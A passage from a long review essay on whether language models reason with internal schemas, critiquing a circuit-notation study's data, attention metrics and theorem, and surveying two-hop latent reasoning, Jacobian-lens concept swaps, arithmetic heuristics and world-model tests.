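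Their definition of a schema is much broader than a template with slots. Two prompts that produce any difference in a model's activity also differ in how they activate its knowledge, so it's hard to imagine a result that would count against the model having a schema. The definition also calls a schema "graph-like", but none of the experiments looks for nodes, links or slots.

### The circuit task

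Each problem describes a logic circuit with five or six inputs and 12 to 16 gates. Every input is 0 or 1, and every gate calculates a 0 or 1 from its inputs. The model has to say how many of the circuit's outputs would change if one input flipped.

The paper's example has 16 gates and two outputs, and the question is what happens when input IN_3 flips from 0 to 1. Neither output changes. The first comes from a NOR gate, which gives 1 only if all its inputs are 0. One of its inputs is "IN_3 or not IN_3", which is always 1, so the output stays at 0. The second comes from a NAND gate, which gives 0 only if all its inputs are 1. Two of its inputs stay at 0, so the output stays at 1.

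These are some of the results:

| Notation | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 100% | 100% |
| Netlist (a hardware description) | 92.5% | 100% |
| Graph adjacency list | 90% | 100% |
| Natural language | 88.75% | 100% |
| Compact gate notation | 83.75% | 85.42% |
| Dependency chains | 73.75% | 79.17% |
| Reverse Polish notation | 71.25% | 72.08% |
| Dataflow language | 45% | 85.42% |
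| Constraint satisfaction | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Partial truth table | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Petri nets | 13.75% | 20.83% |
| Signal propagation trace | 12.5% | 20.42% |

The paper reports using 100 questions, but GPT-5-chat scored 21.25% with no variation between runs, which isn't a whole number of correct answers out of 100. All the scores are consistent with 80 questions. If there were 80, each question counts for 1.25 points, and Qwen3-32B's scores on natural language and the adjacency list differ by one question.

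Natural language ranked sixth of the 15 notations for accuracy in Qwen3-32B and tied for first in GPT-5-chat, so it was not a bottleneck for the stronger model on this task. In Yang and colleagues' table, GPT-5-chat's prompts were 3.6 times as long in natural language as in Boolean expressions, but its answers were only 22% longer. The table therefore does not support their claim that the model wrote nearly four times as much in natural language, which they offer as a reason to look beyond accuracy.

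Formal notation has not always helped in other research either. *SR-LLM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that early attempts to give LLMs structured representations of sentence meaning, without examples, made performance worse.

### What the prompts leave out

The comparison is fair only if all 15 notations contain the same information. In the printed examples they do not, although Yang and colleagues say that they do.

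The clearest case is the signal propagation trace, on which both models did worst. It gives the values that enter each gate but not where they come from. In one entry, G1 is a NOT gate that receives 0 and outputs 1. Three of the circuit's inputs are 0, including IN_3, and G1 could be connected to any of them. Flipping IN_3 would change G1's output only if G1 were connected to IN_3. Nobody could reliably solve such problems from this prompt, whatever schema they had.

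Three notations with middling scores have smaller defects:

- Compact gate notation uses the letter N for NOT, NAND and NOR. With one input the gate must be NOT, but with two or three it could be either of the others.
- Reverse Polish notation puts each gate after its inputs but doesn't say how many inputs it has. The sequence "IN_5 IN_0 IN_5 IN_4 OR" could mean an OR of two, three or four of these signals.
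- The dependency chains write each negation twice. They describe G1 as NOT(¬IN_5), which literally means IN_5, although the gate should output the opposite.

GPT-5-chat beat Qwen3-32B by only 1 to 5 points on these three, as one would expect if the prompts themselves were the limit.

The two scores of 21.25% are harder to explain. Both models averaged 17 correct answers out of 80 on both notations, which have little in common. According to the paper, the partial truth table traces the gates' values in order, so it may have the same defect as the signal trace. The constraint format lists the rules that connect the signals, which should be enough. The models may often have given a default answer, such as 0. A model that always gave the same answer would get the same score in every notation, and GPT-5-chat was also within one question of 17 on Petri nets and the signal trace. If all the circuits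 have two outputs, like the printed one, random guessing would score 33%, better than either model did on any of these four notations. The models' individual answers would show whether they had a default.

Other notations leave the reader less to work out. Four of the 16 gates in the printed circuit affect neither output. The Boolean expressions omit these gates because each expression starts from an output and expands only what feeds it. The expressions also show "IN_3 or not IN_3" directly, whereas a reader of the netlist has to combine two gates to find it.

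Notation still has some effect. The dataflow example lists every gate with its type and inputs, yet Qwen3-32B scored only 45% on this notation, compared with 92.5% on the netlist. The Petri-net example also seems to include the connections, but its conventions fit the task badly. In a standard Petri net, an event happens only when all the places that feed it hold tokens, whereas a NOT gate has to output 1 when its input is 0.

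Yang and colleagues attribute the success of Boolean expressions to their order, which follows the signals through the circuit. They say the adjacency list lacks this order, but the printed example lists the gates one by one, each after the gates it depends on. Familiarity is another explanation, since the models' training data probably contains far more Boolean formulas than circuits written as Petri nets. Neither explanation requires the model to represent the circuit internally as a graph.

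### Two measures of attention

To connect accuracy with internal schemas, the paper proposes two measures of Qwen3-32B's attention. Let $A^{(l)}_{i,j}$ be how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ in layer $l$, in a model with $L$ layers and a prompt of $N$ tokens.

The Knowledge Activation Index (KAI) is meant to show how well a notation directs the model to relevant knowledge. It combines two quantities. One is the entropy of the attention, which is high when attention is spread over many tokens:

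$$H^{(l)} = -\frac{1}{N\ln N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A^{(l)}_{i,j}\ln A^{(l)}_{i,j}$$

The other is $F^{(l)}$, the share of attention that goes to a set $\mathcal{K}$ of tokens that matter for the logic. Then

$$F^{(l)} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{K}} A^{(l)}_{i,j}, \qquad \text{KAI} = \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\big(1-H^{(l)}\big)F^{(l)}\Big]^p$$

The power $p$ exaggerates differences. KAI is high when attention is concentrated and falls on the chosen tokens.

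The Knowledge Organization Index (KOI) is meant to show how consistently the model organizes that knowledge. It treats each layer's attention pattern as one long vector $V^{(l)}$ and compares neighbouring layers:

$$\text{KOI} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=2}^{L}\left(\frac{V^{(l)}\cdot V^{(l-1)}}{\lVert V^{(l)}\rVert\,\lVert V^{(l-1)}\rVert}\right)^q$$

KOI is high when each layer attends much as the one before it does. A high KOI isn't obviously good. The three-stage mechanism for patterns of nonsense words, for example, requires early, middle and late layers to attend differently.

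Yang and colleagues call the two measures "exploratory proxies" rather than direct measures of schemas. But they also write that their findings "prove" that a notation's features dictate how well the internal schema works.

The paper does not report how closely either measure follows accuracy, so the rank correlations here come from a separate calculation using its table for Qwen3-32B. Over the 15 notations, the correlation with accuracy is about 0.29 for KAI and 0.17 for KOI. Neither is distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level, which with 15 items requires a correlation above about 0.52.

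Even KAI's correlation with accuracy depends on two notations, Petri nets and the matrix, which have by far the lowest KAI values. Without them, it is 0.01. These notations also have the longest prompts, and KAI correlates more strongly with prompt length (−0.47) than with accuracy, although that could be chance too. Part of the correlation with length may come from the formula. If every token spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, $1-H$ would be 0.18 for a prompt of 250 tokens and 0.13 for one of 2,000.

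The paper's account of its best notation, Boolean expressions, doesn't fit the numbers either. It says they score highly on both measures, but their KAI ranks only ninth of 15. It attributes the high scores to each gate having a name that later gates refer to, as in "G1 = AND(A, B)". But the Boolean expressions in this experiment have no named intermediate gates, and the description fits the netlist better.

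### Clusters that exist before the first layer

Yang and colleagues also averaged Qwen3-32B's vectors over all the tokens in each prompt and plotted the averages. The prompts formed 15 tight clusters, one for each notation. In the last layer, notation accounted for 96.8% of the variation between prompts, and differences between the circuits accounted for the other 3.2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model never forms a shared representation of a logic circuit across notations, and call this direct mechanistic evidence that notation limits performance.

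They measured the separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let $a$ be its average distance to the other prompts in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

It is 1 for perfect separation and around 0 when clusters overlap. In the last of the 64 layers it was 0.931.

The score was already 0.944 at layer 0, so the later layers preserve the difference between notations rather than create it. Layer 0 contains only the vectors that the model looks up for each token, before any attention head or MLP layer runs. An average of these vectors depends on which tokens the prompt contains and how often each appears. Prompts in the same notation share most of their tokens, and the legible examples begin by naming their notation. The score therefore shows that prompts in different notations use different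 words, which we know without looking inside the model.

The clusters don't explain why Qwen3-32B failed on some notations. It got at least 90% right in five notations, and the clusters for those five are as clearly separated as the clusters for the notations it failed on. The answer could also depend on the small share of variation that does not come from notation, just as the model's predictions followed the weaker pattern in the experiment with shuffled days of the week.

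A better test would be to give the model a netlist and a Boolean expression for the same circuit, find where it represents the value of one signal, and patch that activity from one prompt into the other. If the answer changed as the circuit requires, the model would have a representation that works in both notations. The experiments on opposites in three languages used a similar intervention.

### The mathematics of schema mismatch

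The paper also offers a theorem. It treats schemas as probability distributions and defines the schema mismatch of a notation $L$ as

$$\text{SM}(L) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(s_f^L \,\Vert\, s_\pi^L\big)$$

Here $s_f^L$ is the schema that the task requires, $s_\pi^L$ is the one that the notation evokes in the model, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. The theorem says that the mismatch controls the model's error $d$ from both sides:

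$$\frac{\sigma_{\min}^2}{2}\,\text{SM}(L) \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{2}\,\text{SM}(L)$$

The constants $\sigma_{\min}^2$ and $\sigma_{\max}^2$ are the lowest and highest sensitivity of the answer to changes in the schema. If the theorem were true, designing a good notation would mean making the mismatch small.

The proof measures error as a squared distance between distributions (the Fisher–Rao distance). It first shows that $d$ lies between $\sigma_{\min}^2 D^2$ and $\sigma_{\max}^2 D^2$, where $D$ is the distance between the two schemas. To replace distance with divergence, it then uses the identity

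$$D_{\text{KL}} = \tfrac12 D^2$$

This is a good approximation for distributions that are close together, as an earlier line of the proof says, but the proof then applies it at any distance. The simplest case shows the problem. Suppose the required schema gives a yes-or-no variable a probability of 0.5, and the notation evokes a different probability:

| Evoked probability | Divergence | Half the squared distance |
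|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.94 |
| 0.000001 | 6.21 | 1.23 |

The second and third columns agree for the small mismatch and differ for the large ones. As the evoked probability approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit, while half the squared distance never exceeds 1.24. So the error can't keep growing in proportion to the mismatch, which the left side of the theorem requires. The left side would hold if $\sigma_{\min}^2$ were zero, but then it would mean only that the error is not negative. $\sigma_{\min}^2$ may well be zero in a real network, where activity can usually change in some directions without affecting the output.

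The last step contains an algebraic mistake. The identity gives $D^2 = 2\,\text{SM}(L)$, so the limits should be $2\sigma_{\min}^2\,\text{SM}(L)$ and $2\sigma_{\max}^2\,\text{SM}(L)$. The proof derives these limits but then changes the 2 to ½ when simplifying, which makes the upper limit a quarter of what the argument supports.

Even a corrected proof would not be evidence for schemas, because the theorem assumes that the model first turns a question into a schema and then turns the schema into an answer. Almost anything satisfies this assumption, since one could call the model's answer its "schema" and let the second step do nothing. The theorem also requires every notation to preserve the whole problem, but the signal propagation trace does not. The experiments never estimate the mismatch, and the paper gives no method for finding the schema that a task requires.

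### Writing a schema into the prompt

A more direct approach is to put the schema into the prompt as text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Schema for In-Context Learning*, proposed a method of this kind in October 2025, and Yang and colleagues cite it as support. In its full form it has five steps:

1. The model writes a short, general description of the new problem, which serves as a preliminary schema.
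2. The system looks for a similar schema among those from earlier problems.
3. It retrieves worked examples associated with that schema.
4. The model revises its preliminary schema in the light of this material. Chen and colleagues call this step activation.
5. The model answers the question with the revised schema in front of it.

In the experiments the researchers chose the schema templates by hand instead of having the system retrieve them.

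One of their prompts shows what such a schema looks like. The new question asks for the angle between two photons produced when an electron and a positron collide at different speeds. The example is a similar question about a proton and an antiproton. Its schema is a paragraph of general facts, including that photons have no mass and that collisions conserve energy and momentum. The answer given for the example, 120 degrees, is wrong because it violates the conservation of momentum stated in the schema. The proton and antiproton have the same mass and approach each other at the same speed, so their total momentum is zero and the photons must fly off in opposite directions, at 180 degrees.

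The first version of the paper tested six models on graduate-level chemistry and physics questions. When the example was nearly the same as the question, the method raised accuracy by up to 39.7 percentage points over giving the example alone (from 49.5% to 89.2%, for Llama-3.1 on chemistry). A revised version from March 2026 used a stricter baseline, in which the models also wrote out their reasoning. The average gain over seven models was 5.1 points, and the gains were statistically significant for five of them, but not for GPT-4o or Qwen-3. When the example differed considerably from the question, the gain was 3.5 points and not significant.

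The method seems to help some models, mostly when they have a relevant example to work from, but the schema is not necessarily the reason. The method also has the model write about the problem before the final step, which gives it more computation and more text to draw on. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini did worse when they gave it the example's schema but left out the activation step. This suggests that revising the schema helps, but leaving out activation also removes a step of work. A fairer control would have the model write and revise non-schema notes of the same length.

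The paper's first and revised versions draw different conclusions about models' internal schemas. The abstract of the first version says that many LLMs "lack the capacity" to form and use internal schemas on their own. The revised version refers to "schema dormancy", the idea that schemas lie inactive in a model until something activates them. Supplying a schema as text could improve a model's accuracy whether its own schema is missing or dormant. The text could also help because it contains useful facts, as a formula sheet might help a student, so accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases.

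The revised paper includes one test that looks inside a model. It uses a deliberately vague passage about sorting items into groups, which psychologists have long used to study schemas. Readers find the passage hard to follow until they learn that it is about washing clothes. The model had to choose whether the passage described laundry or dishwashing. Before the passage, it saw the words "Washing Machine", the misleading word "Kitchen", or neither. Chen and colleagues report that activating a schema lowered the entropy of the model's attention. But "Washing Machine" is also an obvious clue to the answer "Laundry", and a model that focused on the clue would also show lower entropy. Chen and colleagues leave how schema prompts affect a model's internal behaviour to future work.

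## Hidden intermediate steps, arithmetic and maps: what reasoning runs on

If LLMs reason with schemas, three things should follow. When a model solves a problem in steps, replacing an intermediate result should make the later steps use the new one. The model should be able to apply one procedure to many contents, including new ones. And its answers should be consistent, because they draw on the same structure. For example, a model with a map of Manhattan should treat an intersection the same way whichever route led there.

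The evidence for swappable intermediate steps is now fairly good. The evidence for single procedures is mixed, and models have done worst on agreement.

### Two-hop questions without written reasoning

The question about the state containing Dallas is a two-hop question, because the answer depends on a fact (Texas) that the question does not mention. A model that writes out its reasoning can state the intermediate fact and read it back. Otherwise it has to find the fact and use it in a single pass through its layers.

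A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "the United States" because it had often seen Johansson's name near those words, or because it guessed a common answer. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, when the best models knew both facts, they could combine them about 80% of the time if the intermediate fact was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year.

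Testing models on invented facts rules out shortcuts more firmly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts of the form "A leads to B" and on some two-hop questions. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared inside two-hop questions. If we call those the practised facts, the results on new questions were:

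| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | perfect after long training |
| unpractised | practised | improved later in training |
| practised | unpractised | near chance |
| unpractised | unpractised | near chance |

By layer 5, the model had usually worked out the intermediate entity. The researchers replaced its vector with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training this made the answer wrong, but later it usually didn't, and accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. So the model learned to represent the entity in much the same way whichever fact it came from.

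The failures came from the upper layers. On a one-hop question, the lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers only have to translate it into an output. On a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up a second fact, and the model had learned to do this only for facts used as the second hop in training. It had something like a slot for the intermediate entity, but no general procedure for using the slot's contents.

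When Zhang and colleagues made the upper and lower layers share weights, so that the same weights handled both steps, the model succeeded on all four types of question. The looped transformer in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) also reuses its layers, but it was trained to predict every token, as LLMs are, and it answered almost no questions whose intermediate entity was missing from the two-hop training examples. Zhang and Chen then designed models that pass the intermediate entity to the second loop as a token embedding, as if the model had written the word and read it back. Two of the three versions were almost perfect when trained only on answers. With training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the model still recalled both facts.

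Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't necessarily help. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) includes a test whose prompt contains three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Guessing would score 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing. Other wordings and other kinds of fact gave similar results.

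Larger models do much better, at least on real facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered nearly all of 50 two-hop questions without written reasoning. Testing whether it took two steps to do so requires interventions.

### A lens for words the model might say

Those 50 questions come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026), an Anthropic study that draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain has many specialized processes that work mostly in isolation, plus a small shared workspace whose contents are available to all of them. People can report what is in the workspace and reason with it. The researchers looked for something in Claude that does the same job.

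Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector would change if each number in another changed slightly. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers averaged such tables over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. To read a vector $h_\ell$, they calculate

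$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for tokens. The result is a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Because of the averaging, a word ranks highly only if the vector would promote it in many contexts.

The lens gives each token its own direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and it behaves like a workspace only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

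### Turning a spider into an ant

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the model. The researchers then swapped "spider" for "ant". If $V$ contains the two words' directions, they measured how much of each direction the vector contained, $c = V^\dagger h$, exchanged the two amounts with a function $\sigma$, and left the rest alone:

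$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

In a toy residual stream of three numbers, let "spider" be (1, 0, 0) and "ant" be (0, 1, 0). Swapping the spider and ant components turns the vector (4, 1, 7) into (1, 4, 7). The third number, and whatever it represents, stays the same.

After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across the 50 two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

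The direction for "ant" might partly encode "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. The swap of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

They also found the intermediate concepts by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split each average into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions, although that part made up only about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the outside part worked in 28%, which fell to 6% when they prevented the swap from affecting the J-space.

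This is the best evidence so far that a large model uses intermediate concepts in silent reasoning, and that researchers can swap them. It goes further than the original swap of Texas for California because the same method works on many questions and the researchers tested the most likely confound. It does not show how the model uses the new concept. The swaps introduce familiar concepts, such as ants, so the model could still be recalling a memorized fact at each step.

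### One swap for several questions

A filler in a schema should be available to every step that needs it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, from "France" to "China", on several prompts about France. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the answers must all draw on one shared representation, because a single edit could not have changed several separate representations of the country.

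That doesn't quite follow, because the researchers made the swap at every position across a band of layers. Separate copies that each overlapped with the "France" direction would all have changed. The example also worked better than most. The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, and the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Swaps of countries were the most reliable, and swaps of number words did poorly. Most of the failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

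### Processing outside the workspace

Much of what a model does seems to bypass the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

The result was similar for line lengths. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, its output was 46, and a swap in the lens changed it to 65. But when the model only had to continue the text and break lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap had no effect.

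The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to near zero, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Written reasoning can evidently replace some of what the workspace does, so a model's limits on two-hop questions answered silently are weak evidence of what it can do when it writes out its steps.

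The lens finds words, so it is well suited to finding a schema's fillers, such as the spider or France. But the template that determines how they are used may lie elsewhere in the model, and well-practised templates may never use the workspace. Bartlett thought of schemas as unconscious. A lens that finds what the model could report might therefore miss most schemas.

### Replications on open models

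Anthropic asked an outside researcher to review the study. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the evidence is compelling that models store intermediate results in some kind of working memory. The review also includes a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Several experiments worked, including multilingual ones, though some effects were weak. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the replicators made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

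In the most relevant result, on two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. The reviewer suggests that Qwen's vectors for France and Paris may be related in a simple way. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could combine a general "French" direction from "champagne" with a "capital city" direction from the rest of the question, and arrive at Paris without identifying the country as a separate step. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely for Claude, because of the difference in timing, but a plausible explanation of the Qwen result.

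Wang and Reid (*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, 2026) ran a larger replication on the same model. Two-hop swaps succeeded 52% of the time, and swapping one concept across several kinds of question succeeded 42% of the time, close to the original 40%. Removing the direction for a concept in the prompt lost 28% of the correct answers, while removing an unrelated word's direction lost none. These results confirm that the directions affect the answers, but they don't rule out the reviewer's explanation, since swapping a French direction for a Chinese one would change the answer under that explanation too.

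Other experiments gave null results. Qwen could not report concepts that the researchers had injected, and asking it to think of an absent concept did not make that concept appear in the lens. Wang and Reid point out that the lens measures influence on the output, so it can't distinguish a concept that the model lacks from one that it represents but isn't using. The lens would also miss an unused schema for this reason.

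There is also evidence that some decisions happen outside the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports swaps of internal states in Llama-3.1-8B on a task where the model has to decide between pieces of evidence. A full swap moved the measure of the model's decision to 0. Swapping only the part outside the J-space also moved it to 0, while swapping only the J-space part left it at 0.467. In this model at least, some reasoning must therefore take place outside the J-space.

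*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes similar interventions on vision-language models. These redirected answers to multi-step questions about national flags, though with only 40 cases. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours certain kinds of direction over others. They take no position on whether those directions amount to a workspace.

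### Looking up an answer or passing it on

Suppose one part of a network sends a message to another part, which then gives the answer. The message might contain an intermediate fact used to look up the answer, or it might already contain the answer. Swapping the message changes the output in both cases, so a changed output doesn't show which kind of message was sent. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) presents a test that can distinguish the two cases.

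Researchers built a small language model in which one module reads who holds each object and another reads where each person is. The modules can communicate only through a shared workspace. In one input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers took the first module's message from the second input, inserted it while the model processed the first input, and asked where the football was.

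| What the second module does | Answer |
|---|---|
| ignores the message | room |
| passes on an answer from the message | kitchen |
| looks up Bill's location in its own memory | hospital |

With the swap, the main models gave the equivalent of "hospital" in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without it. The message worked by changing the second module's memory queries. When He and Wu restored the original queries but kept the new message, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

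This is very close to what a schema should do. The model finds the holder, puts the name in an open slot, and uses it to retrieve a location it learned from the prompt. However, He and Wu gave the model separate memories and a workspace, which removed many of the routes an ordinary transformer could use.

They also trained two models that differed only in their training data. One passed on answers and the other looked them up, but accuracy, ablation and an ordinary swap gave the same results for both. So even if a model answered every two-hop question correctly and a swap succeeded, we couldn't tell which method it was using.

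The same idea could be applied to the spider example, using a prompt that says ants have ten legs in a certain story and then asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has. If swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed the answer to 10, the later step must have used the new concept to look up the number in the prompt. An answer of 6 would be less informative, because it could come from a memorized fact or from the "ant" direction itself.

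### Rules of thumb in arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good place to look for a general procedure. The method children learn for addition works for any two numbers, so a model that had learned it could solve sums it had never seen. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that several LLMs do arithmetic quite differently.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" identified the circuit responsible for simple arithmetic and found that many of its important neurons followed narrow rules of thumb. A neuron might respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range, or when the result should end in a certain digit, and then promote the answers that fit. For 43 + 25, one neuron might promote results between 60 and 70 and another might promote results ending in 8, which together leave only 68.

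Real neurons are messier, and one in layer 30 promotes 5, 05 and 005, but also 948 and 891. The researchers classified it under two rules, one for results from 4 to 6 and another for results with a particular pattern of digits. They found that such rules together, in no particular order, explained most of the models' accuracy. They concluded that the models neither memorize sums nor follow a robust algorithm, and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

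The parallel paths for rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit this description fairly well. So does McCoy and colleagues' study of roles and fillers in GPT-OSS, in which arithmetic was the only one of six tasks without clear evidence of systematic binding.

More recently, Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Patching experiments confirmed that the model used these values at about those depths. Rules of thumb may produce each number, but the model passes the results along in the order the calculation requires. This is a kind of procedure, with slots for intermediate values. It may not be typical, because the arithmetic experiment failed on Qwen, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether multi-step reasoning generally follows the order of the layers.

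Neural networks can also learn a single general method. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point to grokking, in which a network appears to do nothing but memorize its training examples for a long time and then quite suddenly begins to solve new ones. In one case, which Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023, a small transformer learned addition on a very large clock face, where the count starts again from zero. It represented numbers as angles and combined them with identities such as

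$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$$

The identity holds for any two angles, so the network needed no separate rules for different ranges of numbers. But it had only one small task to learn and trained on it for far longer than it needed to memorize the examples. An LLM learns addition alongside everything else in its training data, so its training may never favor a single general method in the same way.

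### Street maps and orbits

A model can be right almost every time and still lack a coherent picture of its subject, as Vafa and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides, and the models almost always proposed legal turns.

The researchers also tested whether the models' answers were consistent with each other. A model heading for a given destination should accept the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection, and it should distinguish between routes that lead to different ones. The models often failed these tests. The street map they reconstructed from the generated routes contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. When the researchers forced the models to take detours, many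 routes failed. Models trained on random walks did better than those trained on efficient routes, perhaps because they had seen more varied turns.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, went on to test what a model assumes when it has little information. They compared a model that predicts orbits to Kepler, who could describe how the planets move before Newton explained the forces behind the motion. They trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, then fine-tuned it on a small amount of data about forces. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have needed only a few examples to get the rest of the forces right. The transformer predicted orbits well but did not extrapolate to the forces that Newton's law requires.

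They used the same test on models trained on the board game Othello and on movements along a simple lattice. These models tended to group situations by which next moves were legal. Two Othello boards with different arrangements of pieces can allow the same moves, so a model doesn't need to distinguish them to predict legal moves. The one-step transformer of Dedieu and colleagues similarly merged different squares of a room if they had the same neighbours. In both cases, the model was trained to predict what came next and learned little beyond what that required.

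The orbit test measures which patterns a model relies on when it learns a new task, so it can miss forces that the model might represent in its activations but not use for that task. A transformer trained only on orbits also gets much less information about physics than an LLM trained on physics textbooks. But the test is still useful, because Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on it also did better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depend on the same underlying world.

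Inconsistent answers can also have a smaller cause than a missing structure. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews research on a test of whether models can track other people's beliefs. Someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model has to say what the person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, an older model, could pass this test but often gave the same answer when the story said that the bag was transparent. Such errors look like a schema applied without attention to the details, much as Bartlett's readers misremembered the ghost story, but later research found that many of them disappeared when the prompt stated that the person could see the contents. Those models could represent the belief but had failed to connect transparency with seeing.

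### What each view predicts about unfamiliar problems

The three main interpretations of these results make different predictions about problems unlike those in training. Those predictions matter more than whether we call any of the mechanisms "understanding".

One view is that models mostly combine heuristics, and that a model does well on an unfamiliar problem if enough of its narrow rules happen to cover it. Accuracy should then depend on the problem's content, with errors wherever training examples were sparse, and two questions about the same thing may get incompatible answers. The taxi routes fit this view well. The spider and France experiments are harder to reconcile with it, since separate rules for each question would not require a shared concept. But supporters can always propose more rules, so correct answers alone can't refute the view.

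Another position, argued by Keller and Eisenmann, is that LLMs reason with symbolic intermediate representations that have emerged inside them. They argue that critics who explain everything by memorized patterns misunderstand what optimization can produce. If a model had a fully general symbolic procedure, replacing the names or numbers in a problem should make little difference, provided the model can represent the new ones. Errors should increase with the number of steps, regardless of how familiar each fact is. The transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained failed this test, because their success depended on whether they had practised the second fact. He and Wu's main models came much closer to passing it, helped by their design.

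Beckmann and Queloz defend a third position, that a single model contains a hierarchy of mechanisms. At the bottom are memorized text and shallow correlations. Above these they distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model with conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as the many ways of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. With understanding of the state of the world, it connects facts and tracks changes. With principled understanding, it has a compact circuit that replaces many separate facts, as in grokking. The lower mechanisms remain alongside the higher ones, so it is useful to ask which of them a model uses for a given task.

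This position predicts uneven results. A model might generalize perfectly to one unfamiliar problem, where it uses a general circuit, and fail on another that looks equally easy because it relies on a set of heuristics there. The position matches the evidence better than either of the other views, but it is also the easiest to fit to any result after the fact, a complaint Thorndyke and Yekovich made about human schema theory. To test it properly, researchers would have to identify the mechanism behind a task first, and then predict which new problems the model will get wrong.

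## Tests of the tools: rival circuits, random networks and the choice of unit

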